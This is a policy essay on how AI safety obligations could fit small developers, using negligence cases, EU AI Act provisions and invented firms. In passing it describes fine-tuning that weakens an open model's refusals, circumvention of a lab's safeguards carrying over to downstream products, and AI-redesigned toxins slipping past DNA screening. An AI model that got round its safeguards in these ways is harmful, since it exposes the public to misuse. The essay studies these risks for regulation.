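The usual reply is that a small firm does less harm overall because it has fewer victims. This is often true, and the cost-harm rule already accounts for it. But the argument is about hazard, so it doesn't justify treating a less competent firm differently from a more competent one with the same number of victims.

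### The learner driver

Courts have dealt with this question for nearly two centuries in negligence law, the rules on when careless people must compensate those they hurt. They mostly refuse to lower the standard of care for people who lack skill.

In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. It caught fire, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and shouldn't suffer for not being very intelligent. The court rejected this and asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. It reasoned that a standard based on each person's own judgement would be as variable as the length of each person's foot.

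In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver on her third lesson hit a lamp post and injured her instructor. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, even though her instructor knew she was a learner. Similarly, Firm A's founders may be doing their best, but they have chosen an activity that puts other people at risk.

The standard of care depends on the activity. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder who fitted a door handle had to show only the skill of a reasonably competent amateur carpenter. The court accepted that some jobs need a professional, and that an amateur may be careless simply by attempting one. Similarly, a firm that uses AI to rank job applicants may well need an AI evaluator, while a café that uses a chatbot to write its menus does not.

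Negligence law has its own version of the cost-harm rule. In the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Courts usually consider the burden on a reasonable person in the defendant's line of work, so defendants can't escape liability by showing that the precaution would have been unusually hard for them.

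There is one exception, *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), in which lightning set fire to a tree on an Australian farm. The owner had the tree cut down but left it to burn itself out, and the fire spread to his neighbours. The Privy Council found him liable, but it said that in such cases less should be expected of an owner who is frail or has few resources, because he didn't create the danger.

That distinction fits small firms well. The salon owner didn't create the criminals who send her phishing emails, so it is fair to consider what she can manage. An AI developer usually creates the hazard by building or modifying the product. It is closer to the learner driver than to the landowner, so its lack of skill should count for less in setting its obligations.

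Negligence law isn't enough on its own, because it depends on victims finding out what happened, suing and getting paid. If Firm A caused €2.5 million of harm, it would probably go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. Kaplow notes that fines and lawsuits are less effective against small firms for this reason, and because they have less of a reputation to lose. Economists often give this as a reason to regulate in advance, but regulation often exempts the firms to which that reason applies most strongly.

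### Duties that a firm can't meet

An objective standard still fails if a firm can't meet it. The firm may produce the required documents without doing the work behind them, ignore the law, or leave the market.

Hacker and colleagues found early signs of all of these. Some companies were deliberately putting off compliance until regulators were ready to enforce the act, and some avoided high-risk products. A medical-software company described tenders in which customers asked suppliers to promise that a product met every legal requirement that might apply, now and in the future. Almost any supplier can sign such a promise, and the customer learns very little about the product from it.

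The evidence is limited. Hacker and colleagues drew on 15 interviews and a workshop in autumn 2025, before the high-risk duties applied to anyone, and the German AI Association supported the study. Companies also have an interest in describing a law as unworkable. One civil society interviewee found it hypocritical that businesses had contributed to delays and then cited them as a reason to reopen the law. Still, a 12-person firm facing hundreds of pages of requirements probably won't respond exactly as the legislature hoped.

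Several interviewees also thought the act would favour large companies. Customers assume that a big supplier is more likely to comply, and a big supplier can afford lawyers to reassure them. The Mercatus Center's *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* found a similar pattern across American industries: a 10% increase in regulatory restrictions was associated with about 0.5% fewer small firms and no similar change in the number of large ones. Mercatus generally favours less regulation, and a correlation like this doesn't prove causation, but it points in the same direction as the research on the GDPR.

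Market concentration can be a safety problem too. If ten firms sell CV-screening tools, an applicant treated unfairly by one tool can apply to an employer that uses another. If only one firm survives, she will face the same tool's mistakes wherever she applies. This is a good reason to keep compliance as cheap as possible for small firms, but not to let all ten skip the bias test, since all ten tools could then be unfair to her.

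Small firms also aren't always more careless than larger ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Tailored regulation may not spell relief* describes RAND research that found fewer deaths at workplaces owned by small companies than at workplaces of the same size owned by medium-sized companies. A law that drove out small firms therefore wouldn't necessarily leave the safer firms in business.

When a firm can't meet a duty, the legislature should probably say openly what it wants to happen. Firm C can't defend its model against a state's best hackers. A law requiring it to do so would amount to a ban, but Firm C might realise this only after spending its savings on security consultants. If the model is dangerous enough to need that protection, it would be kinder and safer to tell Firm C that it may not hold the model, or may hold it only on the servers of an organisation that can protect it. If the model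 isn't that dangerous, the duty is too strict for large companies too.

A firm with little capacity to comply can also reduce its duties by attempting less, as the bakery did when it stopped storing card numbers. Firm A could stop ranking applicants and sell a tool that only copies their qualifications into a spreadsheet for a person to read. That tool would need less testing than the ranking tool, whether Firm A or a competitor with 12,000 staff sold it.

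## Can small developers rely on others for the safety competence they lack?

Small AI developers can get much of the safety competence they lack from others, mostly the companies whose models they use, but someone at the firm still has to know what to ask for and how to use the answer. The cybersecurity precedent is the expert-connected firm in Shojaifar and Järvinen's scheme, which can draw on outside security skills. This idea probably transfers to AI better than any other in the cybersecurity classifications, because it could let a firm of 12 people meet a demanding duty without mastering the subject.

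### Does outsourced security work?

Many small firms already depend on outsiders for security. In DSIT's latest survey, 44% of British microbusinesses had an external cybersecurity provider, up from 39% a year earlier. The chief executive of one small business said the IT provider "has the final say in control". Others rely on reputation, and 38% of businesses said security wasn't a major concern when they bought software, because they bought from established companies.

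Research on how relying on outside providers works out for small firms is thin but mostly favourable. *Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* (2023), a systematic review, found 14 studies that touched on cloud computing or managed services. In one, small firms that moved to virtual systems had fewer and shorter outages. In another, outsourcing improved the response to incidents because the provider handled it. A case study described firms that became more resilient after an attack pushed them to outsource.

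Some of this evidence shows only what managers believe. British and Hungarian firms perceived fewer risks in the cloud, which could mean they were safer or had stopped worrying. A better test would compare breaches at similar firms with and without an outside provider.

Managers also have doubts about outsourcing cybersecurity. In *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (2025), a survey in several countries, most answers fell near the midpoint between calling outsourcing reliable and calling it risky, at small and large firms alike. *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026) cites interviews with 12 British organisations that support small firms. These organisations lacked the money and staff to give adequate help, and had trouble covering all the different tools that small firms use.

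### Small customers take what they are offered

The Oxford study *On Small-Scale IT Users' System Architectures and Cyber Security* (Osborn and Simpson, 2017) is the most useful for AI. It draws on 33 questionnaires from small and medium-sized companies and 20 interviews with small organisations, their suppliers and others concerned about their security. Osborn and Simpson call small organisations "price-takers" because they are too small to negotiate and must accept a supplier's terms. Often the only security measure these organisations could adjust in the services they bought was their choice of passwords.

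Small customers also often didn't know what to ask for. A firm might pay for a website without a support contract and then have nobody to fix security flaws found later. Experts can also turn customers away. One IT support company was gradually dropping some of its high-profile clients because access to their systems put its own reputation at risk. Customers with the most to lose may therefore find it hardest to get help.

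The study is small and nearly ten years old, and fewer than 1% of the companies approached returned the questionnaire. Its main finding still seems likely to hold for AI, where a few laboratories supply thousands of customers. Firm A, the CV-screening company, might pay its laboratory a few thousand euros a month, and no laboratory would rewrite its terms for that amount.

### What an AI developer can borrow

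| Source of help | What it supplies | What it costs | What the small firm must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model provider's safeguards | Refusals, filters and monitoring for misuse | Usually included in the price of the model | Test its own product; protect its access keys |
| Article 25 of the AI Act | Documents, known faults and access for testing | Staff time and perhaps a lawyer | Ask for the right information and understand it |
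| An outside evaluator | A test and a report | Possibly tens of thousands of euros | Choose a good evaluator, fix the faults and retest |
| A regulatory sandbox | Supervised testing and advice from an authority | Staff time; entry is free for SMEs | Win a place, carry out the plan and comply afterwards |
| Shared templates and tests | A ready-made procedure | Little or nothing | Adapt it, run it honestly and interpret the results |

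### The laboratory's safeguards

Firm A inherits some protection automatically. A large laboratory typically trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, and watches for suspicious accounts. If somebody tried to use the CV tool to write malware, these safeguards would probably stop them, even though nobody at Firm A knows how they work.

The same safeguards would miss an unfair ranking. Suppose the tool places applicants over 50 six places lower, on average, than younger applicants with identical CVs. Each request to rank CVs is ordinary, and each list of names looks harmless. The laboratory may have tested its model for age bias, but Firm A's instructions to the model and the employer's job description could change the result. Only a test of the finished tool would show the problem, so Firm A remains responsible for that test.

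### Documents and access for testing

Article 25 of the AI Act covers firms that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one and so take over the legal duties of its provider. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council spelled out that the original provider owes such a firm enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access, including for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specifies that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms of use might be enough to do that.

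A separate rule in the same article fits Firm A better, because Firm A builds a new product on a laboratory's model. The rule requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that Firm A needs to comply fully with the act. This rule has no similar opt-out, though a laboratory could avoid it by refusing to serve recruitment companies.

Firm A will therefore have a legal claim on its supplier, which the small organisations in the Oxford study mostly lacked. But the laboratory will presumably draft the agreement and offer every customer the same one. Firm A may not realise that it should ask for test results by age group, or for a month's notice before the model changes. The EU's AI Office can publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help a firm without a lawyer. Article 25 and the other high-risk duties apply to recruitment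 tools only from December 2027.

### Outside evaluators

Hiring an outside evaluator is the closest equivalent to hiring a security expert, but the firm still has to fix the problems the evaluator finds. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small Danish software firms, cites interviews with 32 application security experts that revealed a similar problem with security audits, where auditors find the flaws but developers have to fix them. If an evaluator told Firm A that its tool penalised career breaks, the firm's web developers would have to change the tool and check that they hadn't introduced a new bias.

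Privacy rules make it harder to outsource some of these tests. Testing for ethnic bias may require data on applicants' ethnic origin, which EU law tightly restricts. Under the new Article 4a of the AI Act, a provider may use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data won't do, but it may not give other parties access to the data. Read literally, this stops a firm that can't run the test from giving the data to someone who can. Regulators may decide that a contractor working under Firm A's instructions isn't an "other party", but until they do, the rule favours firms with their own testers.

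Qualified assessors are also scarce. EU law authorises organisations called notified bodies to assess high-risk products, and the German AI Association (2026), a trade group, calls their limited number a persistent bottleneck. The amended act is meant to increase that number. For instance, a body that wants to assess both medical devices and the AI in them can now make a single application. Bodies that already assess such products may also check the AI in them for now, subject to some conditions, but must apply for full AI approval by 28 January 2028.

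This will do little for Firm A, which is allowed to assess its own tool. The act's new list of codes for notified bodies' expertise covers biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in regulated products, but has no code for recruitment tools. Firm A would have to find a private evaluator without an official list of competent ones, which is difficult for a firm that knows little about evaluation.

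### Sandboxes and shared tests

Each EU country must have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. A firm agrees on a plan with the authority running the sandbox, then develops or tests its product under supervision for a limited time before launch, sometimes in real conditions. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

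The EU's AI Office may also set up a sandbox, with priority for SMEs and SMCs. Few small firms are likely to benefit, because it would cover only systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Firm A uses another company's model, so it would have to apply to a national sandbox.

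Sandbox places could be scarce there too. If each of the 27 countries admitted 20 firms a year, the total would be 540, less than a tenth of the number of AI companies that the British government counted in Britain. KIBV warns that a laborious application process would exclude the small firms that sandboxes are meant to serve. It also wants the product of any firm that successfully completes a sandbox to be formally presumed compliant with the law, whereas completion now counts only as evidence. A presumption would make sandboxes more attractive, but it would be risky for a product like Firm A's, because the laboratory could replace the underlying model a month after the tests.

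Shared templates and tests can reach many more firms. For example, the Commission must publish a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk products after they go on sale by 2 September 2027. Tests could also be shared. If a good set of paired CVs cost €200,000 to build and 100 firms shared the cost equally, each would pay €2,000. Somebody independent would have to keep some of the CVs secret, or developers could adjust their tools to pass. KIBV also cautions that a form can be too simple to give an assessor useful information, and the same is true of a test.

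### Less help for Firms B and C

Firm B, which fine-tunes and publishes an open-weight model, loses most of the original developer's protection when it downloads the weights. The model keeps its trained refusals, though fine-tuning may weaken them, but the filters and account monitoring stay on the original developer's servers. If someone downloads Firm B's version and asks it to write ransomware, neither company will see the request. Article 25 gives Firm B no claim on the original developer, because Firm B's programming model isn't high-risk.

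Firm B might even have to help others. If a recruitment company built a high-risk product on Firm B's model, the rule on written agreements could apply to Firm B as the supplier. That rule exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. The recruitment company would then be relying on Firm B for test results that Firm B doesn't have.

Firm B could regain some control by keeping the model on a server and selling access to it. It would then need to build or buy filters and monitoring, and it would lose the users who want to run the model themselves.

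Firm C trains its biology model itself, so it has no upstream provider to supply safeguards or a list of known faults. It could hire a biosecurity specialist to test the model, but few people have the right skills, and some may not want such a sensitive client. Giving outsiders access to the model also increases the risk of a leak.

Firm C does get a little protection from companies that make DNA to order. Many of them check orders for dangerous sequences, so they might catch somebody who used the model to design a toxin. But in October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that screening software had missed AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. Updates to the software caught most of them but not all. Firm C still has to decide for itself who may use its model.

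### Duties passed down by contract

Firm A has powerful customers as well as a powerful supplier. KIBV complains that larger deployers can use contracts to push compliance duties onto smaller providers, even when the provider can't control how the customer uses the system. For example, a multinational might buy Firm A's tool, reject every applicant ranked outside the top ten without reading their CVs, and require Firm A to pay for any discrimination claims. Firm A can improve the ranking, but it can't make the multinational's recruiters read the other CVs.

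The multinational would keep its own duties under the AI Act, including human oversight of the tool. Such a contract would only change who pays if something goes wrong, but that could still ruin Firm A. With a turnover of €1 million, its maximum fine for most breaches is €30,000, while a single contractual claim could easily be for €500,000.

KIBV represents AI companies, and its statement gives no figures on how common these clauses are. The complaint is still plausible, because Hacker and colleagues heard about customers who demanded sweeping promises of legal compliance, and Osborn and Simpson found small organisations squeezed between large suppliers and large customers. In March 2026 KIBV supported proposed amendments against the practice. The July changes to Article 25 strengthened suppliers' duty to help, but they don't prohibit customers from shifting their costs onto Firm A.

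### When one supplier fails

A developer that relies on a supplier is also exposed to that supplier's failures. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Criminals stole billing information, customer data and digital credentials. In the second breach, they got in through one of Fireworks' own suppliers, a cloud company that hosted its research machines.

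Fireworks said the first breach affected a limited number of customer accounts, but the harm extended well beyond those customers. Uber is notifying drivers whose licence details the hackers stole, and state filings already show nearly 7,900 people affected (Stan, 2026, *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*). The hackers also obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces on Notion, a document-sharing service (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*).

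A security failure at a supplier can reach a developer's users. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains how a key that Cursor, an AI coding tool, had given to Fireworks opened a store of records from Cursor's coding agents. Those records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace, where users could have installed it.

Notion disconnected Fireworks and disabled the feature that depended on it. Firm A couldn't do that so easily, because its only product depends on one laboratory's model. It could keep a second laboratory's model as a backup, but it would have to test its rankings on both.

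Security providers can fail in the same way. Sophos' *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers* describes a 2025 attack on a company that managed other firms' computers. The attacker used the company's remote-access tool to spread ransomware and reach several of its customers. *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack* (Haranas, 2026) reports that an October 2026 attack on a backup service from ConnectWise, which makes software for such companies, affected thousands of ConnectWise's partners.

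The ConnectWise attack also showed the value of having an expert. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) reports that one service company in New York State took only a few hours to establish that neither it nor its customers had been affected. Most small firms would have struggled to work that out for themselves.

Even a company that evaluates AI systems can expose its customers to attack. In May 2026 hackers broke into an account belonging to Braintrust, an AI evaluation platform, and may have obtained the keys that its customers use to reach AI models, according to SecurityWeek. Braintrust told its customers to replace the keys. A firm that ignores such a warning could face large bills, because criminals use stolen keys to run AI models at the victim's expense. Greig cites cases in which the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day.

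Sharing a good supplier can still be safer on average. Suppose 1,000 small firms handle their own security and each has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, so about 50 are breached annually. If they all use a supplier with a 1% chance of a breach that reaches every customer, the average falls to ten a year, but in about one year in 100, all 1,000 firms are breached at once.

The safeguards in AI models carry the same risk. If somebody finds a way around the refusals in a laboratory's model, the method may work on every product built on that model, and Firm A will probably have to wait for the laboratory to fix it.

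## How could hazard and compliance capacity both be used to set obligations?

Hazard could determine how much protection a firm must give other people, and compliance capacity could determine how the firm provides and proves that protection. A developer with no safety staff would get a simpler test, more help and more frequent checks, but its product would have to be as safe as a richer competitor's. Regulation researchers have sorted firms by attitude, competence and risk since at least the 1980s, and several of their ideas fit small AI developers well.

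### Persuasion before punishment

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and get tougher only when a firm fails to cooperate. Their pyramid of options has persuasion at the bottom, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and the loss of a licence. Suppose Firm A, the invented company with a CV-screening tool, hadn't tested its rankings for bias. An inspector would explain the test and return a month later. If Firm A had done nothing, she would send a formal warning, and a fine could follow. Once the firm cooperated, she would go back to persuasion.

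*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) calls the approach hugely influential but lists several weaknesses. Gradual escalation is unsafe when the first breach could be catastrophic. It also depends on repeated contact between inspector and firm, but Firm B, which publishes a fine-tuned programming model, can do irreversible harm with one upload. Fines are often too low to deter small operators with little reputation to lose. Critics also object that a firm's attitude can count for more than the harm it did, and that regulators who work closely with firms may begin to favour them.

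Other companies can sometimes put pressure on a firm in place of the regulator. Gunningham and Grabosky, whose work Baldwin and Black discuss, added trade associations and businesses to the enforcement pyramid as enforcers alongside the state. For example, the laboratory that supplies Firm A's model could suspend the firm's access, which might make Firm A respond faster than a fine would.

### Why do firms break rules?

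A regulator can avoid some wasted effort by finding out why a firm breaks the rules. In 1990 Robert Baldwin distinguished firms by their intentions and knowledge, with advice for well-intentioned but ill-informed firms and strong enforcement for ill-intentioned ones. Braithwaite later proposed, similarly, that after first trying negotiation, regulators should keep negotiating with virtuous firms, deter calculating ones, and stop incompetent or irrational ones from operating, for instance by revoking their licences.

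Shojaifar and Järvinen do almost the reverse by giving the least competent firms the most help. That makes sense for firms that mostly endanger themselves, but an incompetent company that transports chemicals also endangers other people on the road.

Sorting firms by attitude also has problems. Research on nursing homes cast doubt on whether the reasons for breaking rules are distinct, and an ill-informed firm can be harmless or very dangerous. Regulators may also be too optimistic about the average firm. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of people would always obey a rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the evaders got caught. Coglianese (2024), in *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism*, argues that improving compliance takes more than pursuing a few "bad apples". *Building Better Compliance* adds that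 resistance is probably much more common when breaches are hard to detect and compliance is expensive. Both conditions apply to safety tests that developers run in private.

Small size also doesn't necessarily mean that a firm knows little about the law or lacks the motivation to improve safety, as *The Impact of Regulations on Firms* (2004) found from interviews at biotech start-ups.

### Lessons from septic tanks

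Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, combined attitude, capacity and risk in one matrix. They developed it with four environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland, for sites that the regulators considered low priorities. Some of these sites are inherently low-risk, because they couldn't do much harm even if badly run. Others could do serious harm, but good management makes it unlikely. Each entry in the matrix shows how much effort a regulator should spend on that combination, compared with other low risks.

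| Firm | Inherently low risk, stable | Low risk through good management, stable | Inherently low risk, may change or accumulate | Low risk through good management, may change or accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, high capacity | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Willing, low capacity | Low | Low | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Less willing, high capacity | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Less willing, low capacity | Medium | Medium | High | High |

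Firms with low capacity get at least as much attention as equally willing firms with high capacity, and sometimes more.

Black and Baldwin tried the matrix on septic tanks, of which Ireland alone had over 300,000. One leaking tank does little damage, but thousands can pollute a lake. Most owners have no expertise and rarely think about their tanks. Regulators at a workshop placed septic tanks in the bottom right corner of the matrix. Since nobody could inspect every tank, the regulators considered sampling nearby water, asking owners to certify their own tanks, and working with the industry on better designs.

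Fine-tuned models pose a similar problem because new ones appear too fast for a regulator to visit every developer. The regulator could instead download a random sample of models and test their safeguards.

The matrix has only modest evidence behind it. Regulators who tried it in workshops liked it, but workshops can't show whether it would reduce pollution. Classifying each firm correctly also costs money, so Black and Baldwin suggest classifying whole sectors and letting field officers make exceptions. Most of the field officers they surveyed thought that advice and assistance were the most effective way to get firms to comply, but they had less faith in general information and education.

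The difference between an inherently low risk and a well-managed one matters for Firm C, the company with a biology model. The model might pose little risk while it stays on a locked server and only vetted customers can use it. If a regulator rated it low-risk for that reason and then stopped requiring the vetting, the danger would return. Regulators should therefore assess a product's hazard as if the firm had taken no precautions.

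### What makes a good threshold?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes four kinds of threshold for AI laws.

| Kind of threshold | Example | When the developer knows the figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of staff | At any time | Says little about danger |
| Cost | Training compute | Roughly, before training | Ignores how people use the model |
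| Model | Score on a hacking test | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of users | After launch | Hard to count for a published model |

They give three practical criteria: how early a developer can know the figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Timing matters because a law can't sensibly regulate how a firm trains its model if the firm learns only after launch that the law applies.

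They mainly advise matching the threshold to the purpose of the law. A headcount threshold may suit a law meant to protect start-ups, while test results suit one meant to prevent misuse. They warn against using general measures of company size for AI safety, because small organisations can build risky models and a huge company may only be experimenting with AI. They think training compute works best as an easy first filter.

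Developers also need to know what the criteria are. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration has regularly blocked releases of frontier models on unspecified grounds. A small firm would find it hard to plan a product around undisclosed criteria.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies at the frontier rather than individual models. As an illustration, it suggests covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

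One of their reasons is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming, partly because it spent more time working on each answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that when progress came mainly from bigger training runs, regulators could see who was scaling up and roughly predict the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that some dangers, such as a disloyal employee or a stolen algorithm, come from how a company operates rather than from any one model.

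Their proposal fits the largest laboratories well but would leave out Firm C. They acknowledge that dangerous abilities could spread to developers far behind the frontier and write that "we do not have any very good answer" to how the law should deal with them.

One part of the proposal would still work for small firms. A law could require disclosures at regular intervals and before any major decision that might increase the danger. It would then not have to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly modify old ones.

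### An illustrative procedure

The procedure below combines these ideas. It is only an illustration, and no regulator has adopted or tested it.

1. Hazard sets the minimum protection. The regulator considers what the product is for, how many people it affects, what data the model learned from, and whether the firm could withdraw it.
2. Threat exposure sets the security level. A firm needs enough security to stop the attackers who are likely to want what it has.
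3. Compliance capacity sets the route, which means the form of proof, the help on offer, the timetable and how often someone checks.
4. Certain events trigger a reassessment, such as a new release, a tenfold increase in users, a serious incident or a plan to publish the model.

The first step resembles the advice in Ragnar Löfstedt's 2011 review of British health and safety law. According to *Loftstedt* (2011), a summary by the training company RRC, he wanted small firms to get more help and wanted rules to depend on risk rather than company size, because small businesses often do dangerous work.

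Weighing costs against harm gives no clear answer for very unlikely catastrophes, so legislators would have to decide how cautious to be. Baldwin and Black (2016) argue in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* that choosing which risks to prioritise is inescapably political.

For the third step, a firm with little expertise could follow a prescribed test, while a firm with its own evaluators could use another test if it showed that it was at least as good. Some small firms would prefer the prescribed test. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* explains that when a law sets only a goal, they may face disproportionate costs in working out how to meet it. The review also cites an argument for strict rules where failure could be catastrophic, so firms like C might get less choice of method, however skilled they were.

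Regulators need to be careful when they give firms extra time to comply. *Managing Discretion* (Black, 2001) describes how inspectors often tolerate less than full compliance for a limited period. That is reasonable for late paperwork, but if a product is dangerous, the extra time should come before launch so that other people don't bear the risk while the firm catches up.

A firm with low capacity would also get more frequent checks at first. As it became more competent, it would get fewer checks and more freedom, so it would have less reason to stay ignorant.

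### Applying it to Firms A, B and C

| | Firm A (CV screening) | Firm B (published fine-tune) | Firm C (biology model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum protection | Rankings that pass a bias test | Safeguards nearly as strong as the original model's | Independent evaluation for misuse before outsiders get access |
| Security | Enough to stop ordinary criminals | Enough to stop tampering with the published files | Possibly enough to stop state hackers |
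| Proof | Standard test and a short form | Raw results of a standard test | The evaluator's report |
| Help | Ready-made CVs and an adviser's visit | A set of dangerous requests and a template policy | Help with finding and paying an evaluator |
| Timetable | Test before launch; six more months for full paperwork | Test before publication; three more months for a written policy | No outside access until the evaluation is complete |
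| Checks | After three months, then yearly | Random retests of published versions | Yearly |
| Reassessment | The laboratory changes its model, or use grows tenfold | Each new version | New training data, or a plan to publish |

Suppose the law allows a hiring tool to rank older applicants, on average, at most one place lower than younger applicants with the same CV. Firm A runs the standard test and finds a gap of six places, so it must fix the tool before selling it. A competitor with 12,000 staff would have the same limit, but it could design its own test and defend it to the regulator.

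In the earlier example, Firm B's fine-tuned version refused 350 of 500 dangerous requests, while the original refused 480. If the law required at least 470, the firm couldn't publish its version yet. Its engineers may be able to repair the safeguards quickly, and the regulator can check the result by downloading the model and testing it on requests the firm hasn't seen.

Firm C has the strictest minimum obligations and may also need the most help. While it waited for an evaluator, it could keep using the model for its own research as long as the model was kept secure, on someone else's servers if necessary.

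A law that exempted every firm with fewer than 50 staff would require none of this from any of the three. It would also impose the full list of duties on a company with 12,000 staff that used AI only to sort invoices, whereas the procedure would require very little of that company.

The two approaches also differ as a firm grows. If Firm A gained a multinational as a customer, it might screen 500,000 applicants a year instead of 20,000, still with a staff of 12. Under a law based on headcount, its obligations would stay the same. Under the procedure, the regulator would reassess Firm A and might require it to test for more kinds of bias or test more often.

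### Would regulators know enough?

Regulators would know much less about the products than the firms do, and assessing every firm in detail would be expensive. They could begin by asking firms only for facts, on a short form. If they used the answers to select a tenth of Britain's AI companies for a two-day assessment, about five people could do the work in a year, instead of the 53 needed to assess them all. Blanc and Faure (2018) describe a similar way of planning inspections, in which inspectors concentrate on firms where harm is more likely or would be more severe.

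A form would miss anonymous developers and anyone who didn't return it. Random tests of published models would catch some of them, but not a firm that sold a dangerous product privately.

The procedure also depends on the checks happening. *A Reflection on the Current Local Authority Led Regulation Model* reports that British local authorities' proactive health and safety inspections fell by 77% after new guidance. It also cites research showing that small firms often rely on regulators to point out their environmental breaches. If a government cut AI inspections as sharply, firms with low capacity would keep their simpler forms but lose most of the visits meant to catch their mistakes.

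### Would firms game the categories?

Some firms would certainly try to reduce their obligations by misreporting their capacity or hazard. Understating their capacity to comply would gain them little, because it would bring extra visits and leave the minimum obligations unchanged. They would gain much more by understating the hazard. Firm A, for example, might claim that its tool merely "organises" CVs, which could move the tool out of the category that requires a bias test.

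Under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Researchers looked at 391 employers and found bias audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have been covered by the law, but outsiders couldn't tell which ones. A regulator could check Firm A's claim by asking its customers how they use its tool.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a firm's duties depend on whether it finds dangerous abilities in its model, it has a reason not to look. Basing the first assessment on known facts, such as the training data, reduces this problem, and so does making tests for such abilities compulsory for every firm in the category.

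A firm could also split itself into several companies to keep each one's user count low. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among the few firms at the frontier. Their reply is weaker for small developers, because there are thousands of them and few people are watching them.

### Cliff edges

Risk usually increases gradually, but thresholds divide firms sharply, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. If a €50,000 outside test became compulsory once a tool screened 10,000 applicants a year, a firm whose tool screens 9,900 might turn away its next customer to avoid the cost.

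Smaller steps between obligations would help. For example, the law could require a cheap standard test at 1,000 applicants and the outside test only at 50,000. Some firms would still stay just below a threshold, but doing so would limit the number of people exposed to their product. Avoiding a 50th hire doesn't necessarily limit that number.

Compliance capacity would create smaller cliff edges because it never changes the minimum. A growing firm might still suddenly lose its subsidised evaluator, so the government should withdraw that kind of help gradually.

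### When a firm can't meet the minimum

Some firms would have to delay or abandon a product. Suppose Firm C can't get an evaluator for nine months but has only enough money for six. It could look for investors, sell research services without sharing the model, or merge with a larger company. If none of these worked, it would close, and the world might lose a useful medicine even if the evaluation would have shown that the model was harmless.

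A legislature could reduce this risk by paying for more evaluators and setting a deadline for the regulator to arrange each evaluation. Automatic approval after the deadline would be a mistake, because untested models would then reach the market when evaluators were scarce.

This is still a serious burden that would fall hardest on small firms. But biotech start-ups already face a similar rule. They can't sell a new drug without clinical trials, however few staff they have, and many license their drugs to larger companies that can afford the trials.
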